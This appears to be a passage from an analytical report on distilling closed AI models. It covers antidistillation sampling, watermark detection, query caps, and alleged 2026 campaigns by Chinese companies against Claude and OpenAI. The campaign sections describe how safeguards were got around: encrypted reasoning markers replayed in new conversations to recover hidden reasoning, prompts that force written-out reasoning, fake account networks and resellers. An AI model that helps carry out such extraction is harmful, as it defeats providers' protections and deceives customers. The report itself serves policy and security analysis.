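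The result about $Q$ matters most for a query cap. A cap of 10,000 would stop a copier just short of $2D$ on these problems, so limiting queries makes altered outputs harder to repair. But honest users also have to retry. If every problem were equally hard, a teacher with 87% accuracy would need $1/0.87\approx1.15$ attempts per correct answer, and one with 70% accuracy would need $1/0.70\approx1.43$. A researcher who needs correct answers would therefore use up a cap about 24% faster with the 70% teacher. Libon and colleagues suggest testing defences against an attacker given as many queries as an honest user would need, which they call the matched-utility budget. At the stronger settings they examined, that budget was enough for a near-complete recovery.

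Javaheri and colleagues, whose work on summaries appears in the previous section, also tested whether the harm from antidistillation sampling lasts through reinforcement learning. They used settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests for a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama student with 3 billion.

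| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, after distillation | Qwen, after reinforcement learning | Llama, after distillation | Llama, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% | – | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher cut by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher cut by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher cut by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

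The two milder settings had no lasting effect on the Qwen student. The most extreme one did, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. The averages are weak evidence that altered traces are still worth stealing, because the Qwen student reached almost the same score without distillation. The results on the Minerva problems are more informative. Reinforcement learning alone gave 36.9%, and adding distillation gave about 39%, whether the traces were unaltered or altered at either of the milder settings.

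The Llama results support the defence. Students trained on altered traces finished below a student trained without the teacher's traces. The gap between unaltered traces and the 10% setting grew during reinforcement learning, from 1.4 points to 5.6. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher, but that would still protect the provider. They found that weaker settings barely affected the Llama student after distillation, and they doubt that any company would accept a 10% loss in its own model.

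All these experiments used small models and mostly school or competition mathematics. Altering outputs can probably raise a copier's costs, but no method has yet been shown to stop a capable copier without noticeably harming the product. Most of these methods alter reasoning traces, which the leading providers already hide. A provider that shows only summaries and answers would have to degrade those instead, and customers rely on them directly.

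### Marks that reveal copying afterwards

A provider can instead watermark its text without lowering the quality. Many text watermarks choose each token using a pseudorandom number computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. In the first section's example, where the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 70%, the word would still appear about 70% of the time across many contexts, but the key would determine which ones. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern the key creates. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three different watermarks carried over reliably into students.

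Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, built a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. It measures how closely those answers resemble text marked with the real key, after removing what unmarked models have in common. It then repeats the measurement with $M$ decoy keys that the provider never used. The probability that the real key would rank so high by chance is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{M+1}$$

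With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. At that false-alarm rate, the test detected 79% of distilled students when the watermark depended on the previous token and 45% when it depended on the previous three. The previous best test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The mark survived reinforcement learning and compression of the student, whether by storing its weights less precisely or by deleting some of them. Further training on unmarked text can make the mark hard to detect from the student's answers, although it stays in the weights. A provider could therefore find the mark if the student's developer publishes the weights, but might miss it if the student is available only through an API.

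Copiers can also attack the mark before training by paraphrasing the answers they collect. According to *Asking Back* (2026), this can remove marks that depend on individual tokens while keeping the knowledge. Marks in a model's behaviour may be harder to remove. *Asking Back* used habits of interaction, which students reproduced with 45% to 89% relative fidelity depending on the model family. Ma and colleagues planted a secret trigger and response in 10% of traces. Five test queries detected it every time in one 8-billion-parameter student, with no false alarms, and it remained detectable after paraphrasing. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) passed a mark to a student through the teacher's scores alone. That mark was still detectable after more training, though deliberate removal weakened it further.

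Ordinary products are already starting to mark their outputs for reasons other than preventing distillation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to machine-readable marks in Claude models launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026, under a code of practice linked to the EU's AI Act. Marks don't reduce what a student model can learn from a given number of answers, so they can't justify a higher query cap as a working antidistillation method could. They give the provider evidence after distillation has happened, which may deter a university or company with a reputation to lose.

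### Secret changes and honest research

In a joint September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the campaigns gain less. Altering only suspects' responses spares most customers the loss of accuracy. But the same advisory describes distillers running elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A researcher would probably also miss changes subtle enough to pass those checks. Some academic work tries to make changes this subtle. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, alters only a few influential parts of each trace.

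At least one provider may already have secretly changed what a model receives in real users' sessions. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that reportedly showed the API silently adding fake tool definitions to some sessions.

The harm to research depends on how often providers suspect the wrong people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so 92% of the accounts receiving altered answers belong to honest customers. Researchers would probably be over-represented among them, as among wrongly blocked requests. Unlike researchers who are banned, those who receive altered answers may not know they have anything to appeal.

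A wrongly suspected researcher would be measuring the model and the defence together. If the defence shifts the model's accuracy by $b$, the typical error of an estimate from $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+b^2}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of the altered model. With $p=0.82$ and $b=0.05$, as in the antidistillation sampling test above, 1,000 questions give a typical error of 5.1 points and 100,000 questions give 5.0. A larger query cap would hardly help. It would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

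Some studies would have more serious errors. A team testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks might underestimate its ability and report that it is safer than it is. DOGe tends to add words of doubt and redundant checks, so someone studying how models express uncertainty could mistake the defence's effects for the model's usual behaviour. If the provider starts altering answers halfway through an experiment, the condition tested later will look worse only because its answers were altered. Another laboratory whose account hasn't been flagged would then fail to replicate the result, and neither group could find out why.

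Even a watermark that preserves average quality can distort researchers' measurements. If the watermark's pseudorandom number depends only on the key and the preceding tokens, the same prompt produces the same first token every time. Without the watermark, a model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 30% of the time, but a researcher who asked the watermarked model 230 times to estimate that rate would get 0% or 100%. Providers can avoid this problem, but researchers need to know whether they have.

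Researchers cannot draw valid conclusions about the model itself from secretly altered outputs, because they have no way to estimate $b$. Such outputs would be acceptable in a study of what flagged customers receive, provided the researchers knew about the flag. An open refusal does less damage, since researchers can see and report which answers are missing.

A provider could keep the details of its defence secret and still promise that verified research accounts receive unaltered answers. It could also promise to log every alteration and disclose it before the researcher publishes. Either promise would help a copier posing as a researcher, so the provider would first have to check who is asking. A controlled research environment makes this easier because the provider already knows who is using it and reviews what they take out. The provider can then leave the model's answers unaltered during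 the study and mark only the text it releases.

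## What happened in the alleged distillation campaigns?

Between January 2025 and September 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused at least eight Chinese companies of collecting closed models' outputs to train their own. The published volumes range from 16,000 prompts in two days to more than 151 million exchanges in three months. The accusations are detailed enough to make large-scale unauthorised collection very likely. But the accusers have released little raw data, and some of their claims that one model was trained on another's outputs don't fit the models' release dates.

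### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting past the API's safeguards to take reasoning traces that customers weren't supposed to see.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper along with the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 could have learned from those models indirectly.

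R1-Zero's results support the denial. DeepSeek trained that model by reinforcement learning with no worked examples, so it didn't need anyone's traces to build a strong reasoning model, though it could still have used some. But the denial covers only R1 and OpenAI, and most of the later accusations concern Claude and newer DeepSeek models.

OpenAI renewed the charge in a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and linked DeepSeek employees to accounts that evaded access restrictions. Just Security reports that OpenAI also claimed those employees wrote code to access American models. The link to employees makes the charge more specific than the one in 2025, but OpenAI did not say how many exchanges were involved.

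Google's report, published the same day, named no culprits. It described frequent extraction attempts by researchers and by private companies around the world. One campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google thought the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. If every prompt had produced a full trace, the campaign would have collected enough to reach the low end of the range estimated earlier for broad copying.

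Both companies included researchers among their suspects. OpenAI's memo mentioned Chinese university laboratories, so a university address won't reassure a provider much.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies and gave a volume for each.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
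| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses across accounts and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same people on their own systems. It said it had high confidence in all three attributions.

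In some prompts, DeepSeek worked around hidden reasoning by asking Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This new explanation may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student model can still train on it.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so a quick switch is weak evidence by itself. The timing of the traffic also matched MiniMax's product plans, which is stronger evidence because it connects the traffic to one company's training schedule.

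The volume attributed to DeepSeek, 150,000 samples, was surprisingly small. Interconnects called it barely a substantive experiment and guessed that a small team had collected the samples without much of the company knowing. That is more than the 100,000 traces in the smaller OpenThoughts experiment, but those traces were long and carefully chosen, while some of DeepSeek's exchanges were only grades. The small number also makes the report somewhat more credible, because a company inventing figures to alarm Congress would probably have attributed a larger number to its most famous rival.

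*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a sceptical reaction online. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it collects training data, including in a case over scraping Reddit. The complaint about hypocrisy may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. The article contained no reply from the three companies.

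### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic didn't say how long the exchanges were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The calculation behind the estimate is

$$(3.4+13)\text{ million}\times 10{,}000\text{ to }25{,}000\approx 164\text{ to }410\text{ billion}$$

For comparison, he put the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens and thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the whole collection would have cost between $1.6 million and $4.1 million.

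The length per exchange is the least certain figure. Interconnects notes that Anthropic didn't confirm whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code, and exchanges could differ considerably between them. Both companies wanted agent skills, and most of the tokens in an agent session are earlier text that the model processes again on each call. In the first section's example of a 20-call session, each call handled 52,500 tokens on average, of which the teacher generated 500. If all 16.4 million exchanges had been like this, Claude would have processed about 860 billion tokens but generated only 8.2 billion of them.

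Lambert's range could therefore understate the tokens processed and overstate the text to imitate by a factor of 20 to 50. Even 8.2 billion tokens would be within the 1 to 30 billion estimated earlier for broad copying, so the uncertainty doesn't make the campaigns trivial.

### Alibaba's campaign

The White House's science and technology office issued a memorandum on April 23. According to CNAS (2026), the office found that foreign entities based mainly in China were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

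In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) puts the figure at 28.8 million, and *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives the period as 22 April to 5 June.

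In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed a much larger number to Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July. This period overlaps with the letter's, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million exchanges in the September total can't have been in the letter's. If they all came after 5 June, Alibaba averaged 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks, more than three times its earlier rate of 640,000. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba, in which case its June figure was too low and other early counts may be too.

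Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. It saved the results for supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic says they helped train three generations of Qwen models. The prompts concentrated on software engineering, long agent tasks and writing kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own reinforcement learning systems, a use that counting training examples would miss.

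Under Lambert's assumption about length, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. If the exchanges averaged only 500 written tokens, the total would be about 76 billion, still more than twice the top of the range for broad copying. The true average was probably higher, because the instruction required written reasoning.

### Other campaigns against Claude in 2026

According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi models but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek looked for customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed requests from those it selected. The relayed material included sensitive data, such as live passwords for a Russian government database.

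Both companies also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving the encrypted reasoning marker that its API returns, opening a new conversation and getting Claude to turn the marker back into readable text. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in a little over four hours.

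Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude over 17 days in June and July. In most of them, Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured. Later, Zhipu built cybersecurity puzzles from public lists of software flaws and tried to get Claude Fable 5 to solve them. It gave up because of Fable's safeguards, switched to another American company's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

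The phone maker Xiaomi instead saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to get better answers to train on. Anthropic counted over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days of March and April, most of them starting just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending. It suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect prompts. Lambert noted that good prompts are hard to get, but a free trial is also a common way to launch a product.

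Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. It did not give a volume for either.

These totals count requests, and a request often produced no training example. Zhipu's cleaning requests improved text it already had, and a relayed request first served a paying customer. One company that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 requests just to test different methods of extracting reasoning. Most of the methods failed, but the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

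### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's case involved far fewer prompts. OpenAI says the activity began in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern, according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

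The method closely resembled the one used against Claude. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. They didn't break the encryption or access stored conversations. Even if only one prompt in 16 had worked, those two days would have produced 1,000 traces, as many as the *s1* training set contains.

OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it didn't know whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply. The technique alone can't identify who was responsible, since outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

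### Exchanges per account

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how much usage per account a per-user cap would have had to catch. The table includes only cases with a published number of accounts. For Moonshot in February, Anthropic said "hundreds", so the table uses a range of 200 to 900.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
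| Moonshot alone, February report | 3.4 million | Hundreds | 3,800–17,000 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| Alibaba, 45 days to 5 June | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, trace extraction, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 55 |
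| Suspected users of OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that the 273 accounts sent all the extraction traffic. The averages could also hide wide variation, since a few accounts may have sent most of it.

A cap of 10,000 total exchanges per account would have stopped few of these accounts if their use was close to average. Moonshot's accounts in February might have reached it, and an Alibaba account that kept up its busiest pace would have reached it in about 12 days. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged five or six requests a day, fewer than many honest users make, so a provider looking at just one of them would have had no reason to worry about its volume.

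It is also hard to tell which company each exchange belonged to. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An account may therefore have handled far more traffic than the table shows, and an error in sorting the requests would raise one company's total and lower another's.

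### Weighing the attributions

The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and in its February report Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. The US government is in a trade dispute with China, where all the named companies are based. Outsiders can't check the attributions without the metadata and network records, and Anthropic has published only a few sample prompts, one of which it described as an approximation.

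Two companies described nearly the same trick for recovering encrypted reasoning, and both connected it to Moonshot. Their accounts support each other but aren't fully independent, because American developers share information about such attacks, including through the Frontier Model Forum. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names StepFun, which Anthropic's report doesn't, and the advisory's summary omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic's report names. The agencies therefore seem to have had sources besides Anthropic.

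Outsiders may find it easiest to test the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own. Business customers often keep logs, and someone with enough saved answers from the dates in question could compare the style of those answers with Claude's and Kimi's.

There is good evidence that large campaigns against Claude took place and that the companies with the most detailed cases against them were involved. The exact volumes are less certain because they depend on how Anthropic sorted traffic from shared accounts. Claims that a particular Chinese model was trained on a particular closed model's outputs are weaker still, since the provider can see what someone collected but not how they used it.

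### Problems with the advisory's dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed.

| Listed source | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
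| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the 12 came out after the original R1. The last three also came out after mid-2025, when the period covered by the advisory ends. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't OpenAI product names. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

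The advisory uses the distillation claim to call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. That cost was for the original V3, which could have learned from GPT-4 or GPT-4o but not from the eight later American models. Those models could have contributed to the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 and to several V3 updates later that year. The advisory might be referring to these updates, but it describes R1 as a model released in early 2025.

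The entries for other companies have similar problems. The advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for MiniMax's M2, which had already come out in October. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without an account. The agencies may have listed every American model they saw a company using and then attached the list to that company's best-known product. If so, the accusation of distillation could be right even though the advisory is wrong about which models were used to train which.

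The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 has received the most political attention. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that there was no evidence for the claim. Some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The advisory repeated the accusation in September, stating that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

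Lambert thinks this is unlikely because Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have much effect on K3, given how much work remained after the first fine-tuning.

Anthropic's own report also gives the claim little support, although Anthropic has the records of who queried Fable 5. The report's section on Moonshot describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to Opus models. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The government may have intelligence from inside Moonshot that Anthropic lacks, but it hasn't published any. Moonshot might also have collected Fable 5's answers too late to use in K3. Lambert allows that they could still help train a later model in that case.

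## Can many accounts, resellers or cooperating researchers get around a cap?

A cap on each account barely restricts a copier who can buy more accounts cheaply. The number of accounts needed is

$$N=\frac{Q}{q}$$

where $Q$ is the number of outputs the copier wants and $q$ is the number each account supplies before it reaches the cap or the provider bans it. If an account costs $A$, the copier pays $N\times A$ for accounts, on top of the price of the outputs. Under a cap of $C$, an account that sends $r$ requests an hour and lasts $T$ hours before a ban supplies

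$$q=\min(C,\;rT)$$

Suppose a copier wants a million exchanges, roughly the middle of the range estimated earlier for broad copying, and each account is capped at 10,000. The copier needs 100 accounts. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) mentions a black market in iris scans that could pass the Worldcoin project's identity checks, at under $30 each. At a rough price of $30 per account, the 100 accounts cost $3,000. The outputs would cost about $100,000, at 10,000 tokens per exchange and the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, so the cap adds about 3% to the bill.

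Quick bans would force this copier to use many more accounts. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. On the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign, accounts averaged about 36 exchanges an hour. At that rate, an account banned after two hours would have supplied about 72, and a million exchanges would take about 14,000 accounts. This assumes that the accounts can't send faster, so a low rate limit would help. An account allowed 100 requests a minute could make all 10,000 in under two hours.

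Vetted researchers cost more to recruit, because the copier has to bribe a real one or invent one who can pass a background check. Nobody publishes a price for this, so the $50,000 in the table is an assumption.

| | Consumer accounts, cap only | Consumer accounts, banned after two hours | Vetted researchers, cap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per account | 10,000 | 72 | 10,000 |
| Price per account | $30 | $30 | $50,000 |
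| Accounts for a million outputs | 100 | About 14,000 | 100 |
| Cost of those accounts | $3,000 | About $420,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of accounts for 1,000 outputs | $30 | $420 | $50,000 |

With vetted researchers, the accounts cost 50 times as much as the outputs. The scheme would also be hard to keep secret. If each of the 100 researchers had a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody would is $0.98^{100}\approx 13\%$. But copying a narrow skill may take only 1,000 outputs, which one dishonest researcher could collect alone. An attacker also wouldn't need to spend the $50,000 if they could steal a researcher's password for the price of a consumer account.

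Lowering the cap isn't enough to stop someone who can open many accounts cheaply. In February, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts whose operators, it says, replaced any they lost. With a cap of 10,000 exchanges per account, 20,000 accounts could collect 200 million exchanges. To hold them to one million in total, the provider would have to lower the cap to 50 exchanges per account, which a programmer could use up in an afternoon.

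### Resellers and routing services

Copiers don't have to manage the accounts themselves. Chinese developers commonly buy access to Claude from proxy resellers, known as transfer stations, which forward customers' requests through accounts the resellers control. Qian found typical prices 70–90% below Anthropic's. At a tenth of the official price, the million exchanges in the example would cost $10,000 instead of $100,000. The copier would save money by going around the cap, so $A$ in the formula is in effect negative.

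According to Qian, resellers keep prices low by using free credits and educational discounts, and some buy accounts opened with stolen cards. They may also substitute cheaper models or sell the conversations they handle. Much of this information comes from developers' public discussions and informal conversations, and Qian couldn't establish how much each practice contributes to the low prices. The market is large. CNAS found that the top seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

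Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but they also create a market for people who can pass them. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, brokers respond by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete such checks in person. The check confirms that a real person opened the account, but that person may never use it.

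Transfer stations are one kind of intermediary, and some other kinds are ordinary businesses. Developers use routing services such as OpenRouter to reach many companies' models through one API, usually to compare prices or have a backup when one provider is down. Anyone can also run open-source routing software, such as LiteLLM, on their own machines.

CNAS sorts the evidence of distillation into four types: what the customer asks for in prompts, who the customer is, where the connection comes from, and how the account is used over time. The route a request takes determines who sees this evidence.

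| Route to the model | What the model's developer can see | Who else may know the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | All four types | Nobody needed |
| Cloud platform | Little or nothing | The cloud company |
| Routing service | Prompts, often with the service's identity and connection in place of the user's | The routing service |
| Self-hosted router | Prompts, and the user's identity and connection unless the user disguises them | Nobody, since the user runs the router |
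| Transfer station | Prompts, with a false or borrowed identity | The reseller, in some cases |

Cloud access can weaken a cap even when customers are honest. Amazon promises not to share its customers' prompts or outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. A person with accounts at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon could therefore use the same OpenAI model under three separate caps, and no single company would see the total. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in February, Moonshot's accounts used several such routes, which made the accounts harder to connect.

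Model developers, cloud platforms and routing services could find campaigns spread across them by comparing activity, as NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. CNAS says uncertainty about American competition and privacy law is slowing this cooperation, and asks the government to confirm that companies may exchange signals that don't reveal the content of conversations. Routing services also have little commercial reason to help, since they earn more when they process more requests. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts customers to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on.

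### Shared subscriptions and resold conversations

Qian describes resellers who split one $200-a-month Claude subscription among several customers, giving each an hourly token allowance. They profit because a subscription used to its limits costs far less than the same tokens bought through the API. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. The agencies suggest watching for accounts with high usage relative to the price paid, and for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage.

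A per-account query cap limits sharing more than it limits buying extra accounts. If ten people share an account capped at 10,000 exchanges, they get 1,000 each. But sharing makes users harder to identify, because a provider that sees ten unrelated projects on one account can't tell whether they come from ten customers or one consultant.

Selling saved conversations gets around a cap more completely. A reseller with 50,000 customers who each send 20 requests would hold a million exchanges, even if every customer were doing ordinary work well under the limit. Anthropic has accused SenseTime of buying such transcripts and says some proxy networks save exchanges to sell to AI companies. Qian regards systematic harvesting by resellers as unproven. Anthropic's evidence makes it more likely but doesn't show how common it is.

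These conversations would make an uneven training set, since nobody chose the questions to teach a student model. They could still be valuable for training coding agents, because a programmer's session contains a real task, the agent's attempts and often a sign of whether the result worked. Good tasks are among the hardest things for a copier to supply.

### What resellers actually deliver

Cheap exchanges bought from a reseller are less useful for distillation if they come from the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the resellers.

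In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of 20 resellers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked factual questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones usually miss, then compared the answers with fresh ones from the official APIs. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap resellers are worse is suggestive but not strong.

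Wu and colleagues also caution that a reseller could fail the comparison while serving the right model, if it adds hidden instructions or reuses stored answers. They retested 35 reseller-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, and seven had switched between passing and failing. Their sample left out resellers without an English interface or card payments, so it is weak evidence about the Chinese market that Qian describes.

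Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check their account balance at one of these resellers and found that it had charged them for the extra tokens. On short requests, a surcharge of that size could cancel out the reseller's discount.

Substitution raises the price a copier pays for each genuine answer. If a reseller charges a fraction $d$ of the official price and a fraction $g$ of its answers come from the right model, each genuine answer costs $d/g$ of the official price. With $d=0.1$ and $g=0.5$, the copier still pays only 20% of the official price. The copier must also identify the false answers or end up training on them. A large company can afford to test its suppliers, but a lone researcher is more likely to be fooled.

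Many researchers already use resellers. Zhang and colleagues found resellers' addresses in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. In their initial sample, from two major 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects with public code that used language model APIs went through a reseller. Most authors across the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where American companies don't offer their models. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as misconduct, since official access may be unavailable or too expensive, but they warn that neither authors nor readers can know which model produced the results.

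If a research cap is too low, a researcher who runs out of queries halfway through a study may turn to a reseller. The provider then can't see the research, and the results may be about a different model. These errors can directly affect safety work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some resellers' models scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour as the official version, and others scored well below it.

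### Researchers who pool their answers

Researchers can exceed a cap together without fake accounts. Ten colleagues with 10,000 exchanges each can collect 100,000, the low end of the estimate for broad copying. They may have good reasons to pool their exchanges, such as splitting a large experiment or checking one another's results. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their commercial rate limits to a whole organisation, which prevents some of this, but not between collaborators at different universities, who belong to different organisations.

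A provider could give each project one query allowance shared by all its members, so that a team could not increase its budget by adding members. This would work less well against researchers who split one study into several applications, although someone reading the applications would have a reasonable chance of noticing the split.

People who have never met can pool a model's outputs by publishing them. In March 2023, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The team did not have to send those prompts to ChatGPT themselves, so no cap on their own accounts could have prevented them from getting the data. Training cost about $300. The team had GPT-4 grade the answers and reported that Vicuna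 reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they called this evaluation non-scientific, and the later work on imitation models gives reason to doubt the result.

Researchers have since published larger collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers release the text. One version has about a million user messages in English from some 98,000 internet addresses, or about ten per address, which almost any cap would have allowed. The answers come from 2023 and 2024 models and contain no long reasoning traces, so they would be of little use to someone copying a model today.

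Newer material also circulates. In May 2026, Qian found several datasets of reasoning outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Opus 4.7 was already on sale by then. The datasets didn't clearly say where the outputs came from. The 1,000 questions and Gemini traces from *s1* are also public, and publishing them had a clear scientific purpose because other groups needed them to check the result.

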